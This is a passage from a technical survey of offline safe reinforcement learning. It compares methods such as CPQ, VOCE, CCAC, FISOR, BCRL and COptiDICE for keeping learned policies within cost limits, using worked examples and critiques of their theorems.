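χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. Δ is how much the critic overestimates the average extra risk of the new policy's actions compared with the old policy's. ε_c is the largest such extra risk in any state. The bound falls when the critic overestimates more or the policy changes less.

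With ordinary settings such as γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term equals 1,400 ε_c, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof uses the worst case, ε_c = 2, to calculate how much overestimation would bring the bound down to χ. With these settings, Δ would have to exceed 28, but it can't exceed 2 if the estimated probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore shows whether each quantity raises or lowers the risk, but gives no usable limit on the risk.

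The experiments used five simulated tasks. In two, a point robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, once without toppling it and once without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. With χ = 0.03, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its task rewards were similar or better. Two of those earlier methods also came close to zero failures, but much later in training.

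Even with the limit set to zero, the agent failed fairly often early in training, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the untrained critic's errors. Its average failure rate fell below the chosen limits only after about 500 episodes. The method can start from recorded data, and an offline learner could use the same loss. But an offline learner could not measure the failure rate that sets the threshold, or use new failures to correct the critic.

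### Raising only the cost of unfamiliar actions

Xu and colleagues designed constraints penalised Q-learning (CPQ), which is unrelated to CPQL, for fixed datasets. They decided against simply reversing CQL because the reversed penalty raises the estimated cost of whatever actions the policy takes, including those that the data cover well. In the example, the rare action's estimate is 0.90 whether it has ten records or 100,000. A cost limit of 0.6 would therefore rule out an action that is in fact acceptable.

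CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and then ignores the reward of anything unsafe. It has three steps:

1. **Raise the cost of unfamiliar actions.** The cost critic minimises E[(Q_c − y_c)²] − α E[Q_c(s, a)], where the second average covers only those of the policy's actions that a detector marks as unfamiliar.
2. **Remove unsafe actions from the reward target.** The reward critic learns from r + γ E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d) Q_r(s′, a′) ], where d is the cost limit and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
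3. **Improve the policy.** The actor maximises the average of 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ d) Q_r(s, a).

The detector is a conditional variational autoencoder like BCQ's, but CPQ uses its encoder instead of generating actions with the decoder. Training keeps the encoder's output close to a standard normal distribution for recorded actions. CPQ marks an action as unfamiliar if the KL divergence of the encoder's output from the standard normal exceeds a threshold. For example, a one-dimensional output with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 has a divergence of 0.17, while one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation has a divergence of 4.5. A threshold of 1 would mark only the second action. However, the encoder is also a network, and nothing forces it to give an unusual output for an unusual action.

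The weight α adjusts automatically, rising until the average estimated cost of the unfamiliar actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

Xu and colleagues first used this cost critic with a Lagrange multiplier, maximising Q_r − λQ_c, but this did not work well. They explain that the raised costs spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data. The cut-off in steps 2 and 3 is less sensitive to such distortion. If the limit is 30 and the critic estimates a familiar action's cost at 20 instead of 10, the action still passes. With a multiplier of 1, the same error would lower Q_r − λQ_c for that action by 10.

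One drawback of CPQ's cut-off is that it in effect applies the cost limit to each action, which is stricter than a limit on the policy's average cost. In the earlier example of the slow and fast cars, the best policy drove fast on half of all journeys and earned 7 on average. Under CPQ, the fast car's cost of 20 exceeds the limit of 10, so the policy always drives slowly and earns 4.

When every available action exceeds the limit, the actor's objective is zero for all of them, so it doesn't favor the least dangerous one. In the same situation, the agent of Bharadhwaj and colleagues takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.

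Replacing an unsafe action's value with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and the safe route has a value of −20. An unsafe shortcut is given a value of 0, so the actor learns to choose it. Adding a constant to every reward would fix this when all episodes have the same length, but otherwise it can change which policy is best.

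### What CPQ's theorems establish

Theorem 1 concerns the raised costs. Let ν be the distribution of the actions that step 1 penalises, and let P be the transition matrix from CQL's Theorem 3.1. In a table, the cost critic converges to

Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2) (I − γP)⁻¹ [ ν / π_β ].

The theorem then gives a value of α that raises the estimated cost of every unfamiliar action to at least the limit. An action counts as unfamiliar if it is at least 1/ε times as common under ν as in the data.

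The formula divides by π_β, so the theorem requires the data to contain every action that ν proposes. The theorem therefore covers rare actions but not missing ones, which are the reason for the penalty. In a tabular setting, the estimated cost of a missing action would rise indefinitely, just as its estimated value falls indefinitely under CQL. In the practical version, α stops rising once the average estimated cost of unfamiliar actions is high enough, but the estimates for individual actions can stay below the limit.

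The proof also contains a mistake. Xu and colleagues write that I − γP has only non-negative entries, but its off-diagonal entries are −γ times a probability. The statement is true of the inverse, which equals I + γP + γ²P² + …. This is enough to repair the result. The inverse adds at least the penalty at the action itself, which is at least α/(2ε), so it suffices to choose

α ≥ 2ε × max( d − Q_c, 0 ),

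where the maximum covers all the unfamiliar actions. With ε = 0.1, a limit of 30 and true costs that may be as low as zero, α = 6 is enough.

Because of the inverse matrix, the cost estimate for a familiar action includes the discounted penalties of whatever the policy does next, even though the action's own penalty is zero. With γ = 0.99, an average penalty of 0.3 at each later step adds about 30 to that estimate. That would use up the whole limit in this example, even if every recorded outcome was harmless.

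The first of Theorem 2's two parts guarantees that the policy's estimated cost ends up within the limit. The true cost can still exceed the limit, because the penalty does not correct errors on familiar actions. For example, if the critic estimates a cost of 24 for a familiar action whose true cost is 36, the action passes a limit of 30 and the theorem still holds.

The second part bounds the difference between CPQ's reward estimate and the value of the best safe policy by

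4γ/(1 − γ)³ × [ √((1 − γ)/γ) + √(ε/g) ] × √δ,

where δ limits the squared error of each update and g is the smallest share of time that the behaviour policy spends in any state that the learned policy visits. With γ = 0.99, this is at least 398,000 √δ. The squared error would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹² to bring the bound down to 1.

### CPQ on three robots

The evidence for CPQ is therefore mainly experimental. Xu and colleagues tested it on the same Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d data on which BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian had performed poorly. Each dataset held two million steps, and the policy had to keep the discounted total of its joint torques below 30. They trained every method for 500,000 steps and ran ten test episodes every 5,000 steps.

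CPQ earned more reward than both Lagrangian methods while staying within the limit. Its cost was sometimes lower than necessary because the detector marked some familiar actions as unfamiliar and raised their estimated costs. CPQ also adapted to other limits with the same data, which a policy cloned from the safe records cannot do.

These tasks favour the method in one respect, because torque is part of the action and every recorded step involves some, which gives the critic direct evidence about cost from all two million steps. Collisions are rarer and depend on where the robot is. Later tests on a wider range of tasks gave much less favourable results.

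### Raising the cost of every action

Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VOCE*, use a cautious critic for each quantity. Their reward critic has CQL's penalty. Their cost critic has the upward push of the reversed penalty but not the downward push on recorded actions, so in a table

Q̂_c(s, a) = y_c(s, a) + α μ(a | s) / π_β(a | s),

where μ is the distribution of penalised actions. No action's estimate falls below its target. The table compares the methods on the two-action example, again with an even μ and α = 0.1.

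| Cost critic | First action | Second action | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary CQL | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Reversed CQL | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| VOCE | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| CPQ, if both actions are familiar | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

VOCE is the only one of the four that overestimates the cost of both actions, so its estimates would be safe for checking single actions. Guan and colleagues prove that it overestimates the cost of every recorded state and action if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. Like CPQ's theorem, the result requires the data to contain every penalised action.

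VOCE still uses a Lagrange multiplier. It reweights the current policy's actions by exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/η), choosing λ and η so that the estimated cost meets the limit and the new distribution stays close to the current policy. A network then learns to imitate the reweighted actions. The derivation assumes that some safe distribution is within the permitted distance of the current policy, which may be false if that policy is far from safe.

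Guan and colleagues tested VOCE on four tasks in which a point robot or a car has to reach goals or press buttons, and also removed each conservative estimate in turn. Without the conservative reward estimate, rewards fell sharply. Without the conservative cost estimate, rewards were as high or higher, but costs exceeded the limit on some tasks. This is direct evidence that raising the cost estimate reduces the actual cost, though VOCE itself had difficulty staying within the limit on the button tasks when few of the recorded episodes were safe.

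*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) gives further evidence against pushing the estimates for recorded actions the other way. Tabbara and Sibai train a separate safety filter, which gives each state a safety score and changes a controller's action only as much as needed to keep the score acceptable. A CQL-like penalty lowers the scores of states that a learned dynamics model predicts random actions would lead to. CQL would also raise the scores of the recorded next states, but Tabbara and Sibai block that part of the gradient. The filter generally did worse when they didn't block it.

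On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the filter with the penalty reduced the average normalised cost of five controllers trained on recorded data from 1.49 to 0.59, while their average reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. Without the penalty, the same filter raised the cost to 2.34. Even with the penalty, BCQ-Lagrangian still exceeded its limit, with a cost of 1.40, and the method has no formal guarantee.

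### Costs that depend on the remaining budget

CPQ raises the estimated cost of actions that are unlike the data. CCAC, the method in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), instead raises the estimated cost of situations that would exceed a cost budget. It gives the critics and the actor an extra input κ, the cost the policy may still incur. If a car starts a journey with a budget of 10 and has three collisions, κ falls to 7.

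CCAC labels each recorded state and action with the cost that followed in its episode, so that it can learn how behaviour depends on the budget. A variational autoencoder learns to generate similar pairs for any given budget. A classifier then learns which pairs exceed the budget, using recorded pairs and the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The cost critic minimises its usual error while keeping its average estimate for generated over-budget pairs above a chosen floor. One Lagrange multiplier enforces this floor, and a small network outputs another for the actor at each budget.

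Because CCAC generates states as well as actions, it can also raise costs in states missing from the data. However, its labels depend on what happened afterwards, even if that was due to chance or a later mistake. Dangerous overtaking gets a low cost if no harm followed, while the label for sensible braking includes the cost of a later crash caused by carelessness. The theorem for CCAC has the same form as CPQ's, contains the same mistake about I − γP, and also requires data support for the pairs whose cost is raised.

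Guo and colleagues compared the methods on nine simulated tasks, with limits of 5 or 10 on the total cost of an episode:

| Method | Average reward | Average normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.91 | 0.39 | 9 |
| Cloning of safe episodes | 0.66 | 1.14 | 4 |
| VOCE | 0.32 | 4.31 | 4 |
| CPQ | 0.66 | 14.40 | 3 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.89 | 16.72 | 1 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.90 | 14.40 | 1 |

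Most of CPQ's average cost comes from one task, where its cost was 98 times the limit. Without that task, its average would be about 4. VOCE met the limit on four tasks but earned no positive reward on any of them. Only CCAC combined high reward with low cost on every task.

The CCAC figures are averages over 20 episodes and three training runs, and individual episodes could still exceed the cost limit. On one task, its normalised cost had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.57, so some results must have exceeded the limit of 1.

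In a harder test, Guo and colleagues deleted all recorded episodes with a cost below a threshold, then set the limit at half that threshold. CCAC's average cost was still only 0.25 of the limit, with a reward of 0.85. It must have combined safe parts of unsafe episodes, since no complete episode in the data stayed within the limit.

### Disagreement between critics

A cost estimate can also include an allowance for uncertainty. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train several cost critics on the same data from different starting parameters and use

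Q_UCB = mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation.

An upper confidence bound makes a cost estimate conservative by adding k standard deviations to the mean of several critics' estimates. If four critics estimate an action's cost at 8, 9, 11 and 12, their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 1.58. With k = 2 the bound is 13.2, so the action would fail a limit of 12, although it would pass if judged by the mean.

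A conservative estimate is meant to counter a Lagrangian policy's tendency to favor actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Wu and colleagues measured the critic's error by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing its costs with the critic's estimates. On a button-pressing task and on Hopper, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic underestimated its costs and exceeded the limit. With k = 2, the critics overestimated costs instead, and the policy kept to the limit better.

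An allowance this large also rules out some good policies. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared excess over the limit, which stabilizes the policy near the boundary. New data then come mostly from that region, so the critics' estimates there become closer and the allowance shrinks. With this penalty, k = 0.5 was enough on both tasks.

That last mechanism needs fresh data, which an offline learner doesn't have. Disagreement among critics is also an unreliable sign of error on a fixed dataset, because all the critics may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues found that even the lowest estimate from 20 reward critics could be far too high. The highest estimate from several cost critics could be too low for the same reason.

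An estimate can also be made conservative by adding cost directly where data are sparse. *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests such a penalty on small random decision processes with a cost limit of 0.1. Policies trained with the penalty met the limit consistently, even with few recorded episodes. So did policies from the cautious version of *COptiDICE* (2022), a method that optimises how often a policy visits each state and action. These test problems are small enough to avoid the main difficulty with deep networks, which is deciding how much nearby data an unfamiliar action has.

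### When the data contain few violations

All these methods need recorded costs to learn from. Where accidents are serious, people stop a robot before it crashes, so the data may contain no accidents. Every CCAC budget in such data is zero, so CCAC never labels a pair as over budget.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that such data can still contain states from which an accident is unavoidable. A robot moving fast towards a wall has not yet hit it, but may no longer be able to stop. If an operator halted every such episode, every recorded state will look safe.

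Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations. A large language model uses a written description of the task and the safety rule to write a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule. The researchers check that this function flags all of 100 unsafe steps set aside for testing, and an acceptable share of the safe data. If it fails either check, the language model receives the results and tries again.

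PROCO also learns several models of how the environment responds to actions. It runs short simulations from recorded states, keeps those in which the new, stricter cost function marks a violation, and learns from them which states lead to danger. Where the models' predictions of the next state differ, it uses the most dangerous one. Because the stricter cost function marks violations closer to the recorded states, short simulations are enough to reach them, and short simulations accumulate less error.

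Xue and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks after removing all unsafe steps from the training data. CCAC met the safety criterion on only three, each time with a reward of zero or less, and its average normalised cost was 12.55. They then added PROCO to three other methods. It worked best with FISOR, which tries to keep the policy in states from which it can avoid every violation. FISOR met the criterion on none of the tasks alone and on 15 with PROCO.

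With this improvement, FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. A policy counted as safe if its average total cost was 10 or less, which is looser than the stated aim of no violations. Safety became much worse when Xue and colleagues left out the simulated continuations and used the written cost function only to relabel the data. One of the three language models they tried produced less safe policies than the others.

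PROCO comes with a proof that adding it to a method can lower the estimated danger of a recorded state only if the new estimate still marks that state as dangerous. Like CPQ's guarantee, this applies to the estimates, not to the accidents the policy will have.

### CQL with a Lagrange multiplier on cost

The obvious counterpart to BCQ-Lagrangian would be a CQL policy with a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. A brief search found no published test of this combination, though one may exist. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a typical set of baselines, which includes BCQ-Lagrangian, BEAR-Lagrangian, CPQ and *COptiDICE* but no Lagrangian CQL. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark includes BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, write that their multiplier extends easily to other offline methods based on Q-learning.

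The name "CQL (Lagrange)" can mislead, because the multiplier in this method from Kumar and colleagues sets the weight α and does not enforce a cost limit.

In the combination, a cost critic with CQL's ordinary penalty would make rare dangerous actions look safe, and one with no penalty would keep the errors described in the previous section. A single CQL critic for r − λc could keep the penalty's usual sign, since a low combined value counts against an unfamiliar action. But it would provide no separate estimate of cost for adjusting λ.

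Similar methods have had mixed success in tests. VOCE combines a CQL-like reward critic, a raised cost estimate and a multiplier, and its results vary widely between studies. Guo and colleagues also tested CQL-Sauté, which gives CQL the remaining cost budget as part of the state instead of using a multiplier. It met the limit on four of their nine tasks, with an average normalised cost of 2.29 and an average reward of 0.55. *COptiDICE* reports that critic regularised regression, an offline method that imitates the better recorded actions, exceeded its cost limit when tested with a cost critic and a multiplier added.

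## How can a safety limit be enforced offline without a Lagrange multiplier?

A Lagrangian method updates the policy, the estimate of its cost and the multiplier that weights cost together, so an error in one affects the others. Several newer methods separate these updates. Most keep BCQ's principle of choosing actions that resemble those in the data. Because these methods learn values only from recorded actions, as implicit Q-learning does, few use CQL's penalty. They still depend on estimates or records of cost, and some still use a multiplier.

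### Finding the safe region first

Reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, identifies the feasible states, which are those from which some policy can avoid every future violation. A state can be infeasible before any violation occurs.

Suppose a car is driving on a road that ends at a wall. At each step, the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. From speed 3, a car that brakes at every step moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops, so it needs 3 free cells ahead. With only 2, a crash is unavoidable. An action is safe if it leaves enough room to brake afterwards, so at speed 3, braking needs 3 free cells, holding the speed needs 6 and accelerating needs 10. With 5 free cells, no action causes a crash at the next step, but only braking is safe.

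In general, let h(s) be positive in states that violate the safety rule and zero or negative elsewhere. The hazard value

V_h(s) = min over policies ( max over time h(sₜ) )

is the worst violation that the most careful policy would meet from s. A state is feasible if V_h(s) ≤ 0. Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) applies this idea to recorded data. Its method, FISOR, has three stages:

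1. Learn the hazard values V_h and Q_h, ignoring reward.
2. Learn the reward values V_r and Q_r by implicit Q-learning.
3. Train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections, to imitate the recorded actions with different weights.

In a feasible state, an action with Q_h above zero gets zero weight, and any other action gets weight exp(3(Q_r − V_r)). In an infeasible state, every action gets weight exp(−5(Q_h − V_h)), so the policy reduces danger and ignores reward. Each state has a single objective, so no Lagrange multiplier is needed.

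### How sharp is the boundary?

The learned boundary is less exact than the definition. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, follow FISOR in setting h to −1 where the recorded cost is zero and to 25 where it is positive. Training then moves Q_h(s, a) towards

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) ).

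If a violation is certain in k steps, this gives a value of 26γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive only for k up to 324, so a state counts as safe if an unavoidable violation is more than 324 steps away. With 1 instead of 25, the limit would be 68 steps.

The target also averages over chance outcomes, so FISOR can classify an action with a small risk as safe, even though it is meant to avoid every violation. For example, an action with a 3% risk of an immediate violation and no other danger has a value of about −0.23, which counts as safe.

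Where safe actions are rare in the data, FISOR makes the opposite error and treats feasible states as infeasible. It estimates V_h from recorded actions, using a loss that gives more weight to low hazard values but does not take the exact minimum. With the loss parameter at FISOR's setting of 0.9, a state in which half the recorded actions have a hazard of −1 and half have 25 gets a value of 1.6. Because this value is positive, the state counts as infeasible, although a safe action exists. At least 74% of the recorded actions would have to be safe for the state to count as feasible. In a state classed as infeasible, the policy is still trained to favour the safe actions, but no longer to increase reward.

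The maximum over time causes a different problem once a violation has begun. Inside a forbidden zone, h is already 25, so every action has the same hazard value and the same weight. The policy then imitates the data, even if some recorded actions leave the zone sooner than others.

Like BCQ, FISOR uses a generative model, and it trains its critics without using actions that are missing from the dataset. It drops the cost limit along with the multiplier and treats any positive cost as a violation, so a designer who would accept ten minor collisions per journey can't configure it to allow them.

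### Safe regions with a budget

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, extend reachability to limits above zero. Their method, BCRL, replaces the worst violation with the least possible future cost. Let Q_C(s, a) be the expected discounted cost of taking action a and then following the most careful policy. With a remaining budget of δ, the agent may take the action only if

Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ.

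CPQ, the constraints penalised method, compares the limit with the future cost of the *current* policy. BCRL therefore permits some actions that CPQ would reject, such as a risky manoeuvre after which the driver can drive carefully.

The budget has to change along the way. In a deterministic environment, BCRL subtracts each cost c as it occurs:

δ′ = (δ − c)/γ.

Dividing the remaining budget by γ accounts for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes (10 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 9.09 after a cost of 1. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, in such an environment, a deterministic policy meets the limit if and only if it always takes permitted actions.

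Chance breaks this rule. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action leads with equal probability to a clear road, where the least future cost is 0, or a crowded one, where it is 8. Ignoring discounting, Q_C is 4, so the agent may take the action. If it reaches the crowded road, though, it has a budget of 5 and no action that costs less than 8. BCRL's alternative is a "soft" budget:

δ′ = V_C(s′) + ( δ − Q_C(s, a) )/γ,

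where V_C is the least future cost from a state. The new budget is 1 on the clear road and 9 on the crowded one, for an average of 5. An action is now always available, and the expected cost stays within the original budget. Brahmanage and Kumar prove this for any policy that takes only permitted actions, provided that some policy can meet the limit and the cost values are exact.

The rule can be stricter than the limit requires. In the earlier example of slow and fast cars, the best policy drove fast on half the journeys and earned 7 on average. BCRL never permits driving fast, because the cost of 20 exceeds the budget of 10, so its policy earns 4. In tests on a small grid, where the best policy can be calculated exactly, BCRL matched that policy when there was no randomness and earned slightly less when there was.

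Errors in the cost critic are more serious under the soft rule, because its formula does not include the cost that actually occurs. If the critic underestimates the cost of a dangerous action, the agent can collide repeatedly without using up its budget, whereas the deterministic rule would deduct the cost of each collision.

The algorithm first trains a cost critic, Q_C, without using reward. It then assigns each recorded step a random budget no smaller than the estimated Q_C of its action, calculates the budget for the next step, and runs ordinary offline learning with the budget as an extra input. Every recorded step remains usable, but at low budgets the training data include only actions with low estimated cost. Nothing else restricts the policy to actions within the budget, so the method relies on the offline learner's tendency to stay near its data.

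Brahmanage and Kumar use implicit Q-learning for both critics but note that CQL would also work. CQL's usual penalty would have the right sign for the cost critic because the learner maximises the negative of cost, so lowering the value of an unfamiliar action raises its estimated cost.

### Building safety into the generative model

BCQ's autoencoder proposes whatever the behaviour policy tended to do, including its dangerous habits. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the autoencoder to propose mainly low-cost actions instead. Their method, LSPC, multiplies the loss for each recorded action by

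exp( λ ( V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a) ) ),

so an action with a below-average cost counts for more. Here λ is a fixed setting, not a multiplier that responds to the limit.

As in BCQ, a decoder turns a short vector z into an action, but values of z near zero now give typical safe actions rather than just typical ones. LSPC then trains a second network to choose the z that leads to high reward, while a squashing function keeps each component of z between −ε and ε. BCQ limits z similarly, but LSPC drops BCQ's random candidates and the adjustments to them.

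The approach assumes that low-cost actions are common enough for the weighting to make them most of what the autoencoder learns to copy. With λ = 1, an action whose estimated cost is 3 higher than a safe action's gets 5% of the safe action's weight. If 97% of the recorded actions in some state are this costly, they still make up about 62% of what the autoencoder learns to copy. Neither training objective includes the cost limit, so the designer has to find values of λ and ε that happen to satisfy it.

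LSPC's cost estimates may also be too low for its final policy. As written, its asymmetric loss pulls V_c towards the recorded action with the lowest cost. The critic therefore estimates the cost of continuing with low-cost actions, but the reward-maximizing policy may choose actions with higher costs. Koirala and colleagues, however, describe the loss as a guard against underestimating cost.

### Latent feasibility guidance

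Keswani and colleagues' method, FOCAL, combines FISOR's safe region with an autoencoder, partly for speed, since a diffusion model needs many passes to produce one action. For 1,000 steps with a simulated walking robot, FISOR took about 18 seconds and FOCAL took 1.43 seconds.

Another reason is the exponential in FISOR's weights, which magnifies errors in the reward critic. If the error in Q_r − V_r is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the weight exp(3(Q_r − V_r)) is on average 90 times too large. Implementations cap the weights, but then they can't distinguish between the actions that reach the cap. FOCAL instead adds the critic's output directly to the loss. For a recorded action a and the autoencoder's reconstruction â, it minimises

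- (a − â)² − λ_r Q_r(s, â) if both the state and the recorded action appear safe,
- (a − â)² + λ_h Q_h(s, â) if both appear unsafe.

It leaves out unsafe actions recorded in feasible states, so the autoencoder does not learn to copy them. A standard penalty keeps the distribution of z close to normal.

To act, the policy draws z from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is −V_h(s), kept between a small minimum and 1. Far from danger, V_h is −1 and the proposed actions are varied. At V_h = −0.3, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the proposals stay closer to the most typical action. Keswani and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed settings on four tasks. On a car navigation task, only the adaptive rule stayed within the cost limit.

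The policy then selects from its candidates (16 in that comparison), much as BCQ does. It takes the one with the highest estimated reward among those with Q_h ≤ 0. If none meets that condition, it takes the one with the lowest hazard.

This selection is vulnerable to the hazard critic's mistakes. Suppose all 16 candidates are unsafe and the critic has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one, independently of the others. At least one passes 56% of the time, and the policy then chooses a passing action for its reward instead of choosing the least dangerous candidate. FOCAL makes such mistakes rarer by using the higher of two hazard estimates. Keswani and colleagues found that their critic still classed some unsafe actions as feasible, and they say the method gives no guarantee for individual states. Their theory limits how far an action's training target can move from the recorded action, but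 this limit does not apply to the actions generated in use.

### Ranking safety above reward

A designer may also want to fix an order of priority. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy to minimise cost and then fine-tunes the same network for reward. The name refers to lexicographic order, which considers a lower priority only when options tie on the higher ones, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With several costs, the method can rank avoiding collisions above obeying traffic rules, and both above speed.

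Both stages of LexiSafe imitate recorded actions with exponential weights, which keeps the policy close to the data without BCQ's candidate actions. The method assumes that the network will retain its safe behaviour while it learns to earn reward. To avoid losing this behaviour, the reward stage adds a penalty on cost whose size is set by a Lagrange multiplier, so the ranking supplements the multiplier rather than replacing it.

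Yang and colleagues suggest updating the multiplier with a cost estimated from a random batch of the dataset, but that batch reflects the behaviour policy's cost rather than the new policy's. If the episodes average 20 and the limit is 10, the multiplier keeps rising even after the new policy has become safe. If they average 5, it falls to zero even if the new policy is dangerous. The version for several costs also uses predicted values, which may reduce the problem.

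The theory assumes that no policy under consideration visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the data do. It then bounds the excess over the cost limit by a constant times

c √C √( mL log m ) / ( (1 − γ)² √n ),

where c is the largest one-step cost, m the number of parameters, L the number of layers and n the number of records (a small term for the chance of failure is left out). With c = C = 1, γ = 0.99, 100,000 parameters, three layers and a million records, this is about 18,600, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100. The bound also covers the policy from the safety stage. For the policy after fine-tuning, the theorem limits only the loss of reward, so no result limits the cost of the policy that a user would deploy.

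### Fixed penalties and conflicting updates

A fixed penalty is simpler than an adjustable price. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies*, train a diffusion model to minimise

imitation loss − ηQ_r + λ max( 0, Q_c − d ),

where d is the cost limit and the designer fixes η and λ. Actions within the limit incur no penalty. The method takes the higher of two cost critics, which avoids the bias towards low costs that the lower one introduces.

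The penalty has to be large to be reliable, because the safety bound adds 2ηR/((1 − γ)λ) to the limit, where R is the largest reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must be 200 times η to reduce this term to 1. The bound also adds terms for the imitation loss, the critic's error and any difference between the starting states and the states in the data. It assumes that training finds the best possible parameters, which nobody can check for a deep network.

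In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) handle the conflict between reward and cost in each update. They calculate one policy change that would raise reward and another that would lower cost. If the two point in opposing directions, the algorithm removes the part of each that works against the other and averages the rest. The cost objective still contains a multiplier term. Their bound on cost is relative to the behaviour policy, so it guarantees little safety if that policy was dangerous.

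### Switching between policies

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) waits until deployment to choose how to balance reward and cost. It trains several policies on the same data, each for a different trade-off. In every state, it considers the policies whose estimated cost fits the remaining budget and follows the one with the highest estimated future reward.

Suppose a car has three policies with estimated future returns of 10, 7 and 3 and estimated costs of 12, 6 and 1. With a budget of 8, CAPS follows the second policy, which has the highest return of those within budget. After three collisions reduce the budget to 5, it switches to the third. The user can change the limit without retraining, which isn't possible with a multiplier trained for one limit.

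CAPS can add this switching to an existing offline Q-learning method, so it keeps whatever protection that method has against unfamiliar actions. The weak point of CAPS is again the cost estimate. If the fast policy's true cost is 12 but the critic estimates 7, CAPS chooses it under a budget of 8. Deducting collisions from the budget as they happen corrects the choice later, but only after some harm has occurred. CAPS also can't choose a good compromise if none of its policies offers one.

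### Reweighting the data

*COptiDICE* works with the share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. It looks for a weight w(s, a), the ratio of that share under the new policy to the share in the data. The problem is to

maximise E[ w r ] − α E[ f(w) ] subject to E[ w c ] ≤ (1 − γ) d,

where the averages run over the dataset, d is the limit on discounted cost, and f penalises weights far from 1. A further constraint ensures that some policy could produce the weighted shares, because an agent can't spend time in a state without first reaching it. At the end, the method clones the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.

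In the example of the two cars, suppose the drivers in the data chose the slow policy 80% of the time and the fast one 20%. If α is small, *COptiDICE* gives the slow policy's data a weight of 0.625 and the fast policy's a weight of 2.5, so each makes up half of the weighted data. This even split is the best mixture, which CPQ and BCRL rule out.

*COptiDICE* does have a Lagrange multiplier λ for cost, but it needs no alternation between the multiplier and a policy. With the penalty f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the best weights have a formula:

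w = max( 0, 1 + ( r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s) )/α ).

The function ν enforces the constraint on reachable states and resembles a value function. (In a random environment, ν(s′) means its average over next states.) The algorithm solves for ν and λ in a single minimisation. Since ν depends only on states and every s′ comes from the dataset, the method never has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the dataset.

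The method applies its penalty directly to the weights, whereas CQL's penalty lowers Q-values. The method needs neither a reward critic nor a cost critic. Weights can make recorded actions more frequent but can't add missing ones, so the data must contain enough safe behaviour in the states that the new policy visits. Small samples can also lead the method to underestimate cost. If a dangerous action appears three times without harm, its recorded cost is zero, and the basic method doesn't correct this. The cautious version addresses the problem by using an upper bound on cost. The final cloning step can introduce further errors, because a network that imitates the weighted actions imperfectly will not visit states in the intended proportions.

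### Asking for a return and a cost

The constrained decision transformer uses no value estimates. It is a transformer, a type of network that processes sequences and is used in language models. It receives the recent states and actions and, for each step, the total reward and total cost over the rest of the episode. It learns to predict the recorded action by minimising the squared error.

At deployment, the user sets a target return and a target cost. Suppose these are 60 and 5 in a driving task. If the next step brings a reward of 1 and a collision with a cost of 1, the targets become 59 and 4. The same network can be used with different cost limits. Like behavioural cloning, the method stays close to the data, and it does so without BCQ's critics or CQL's penalty.

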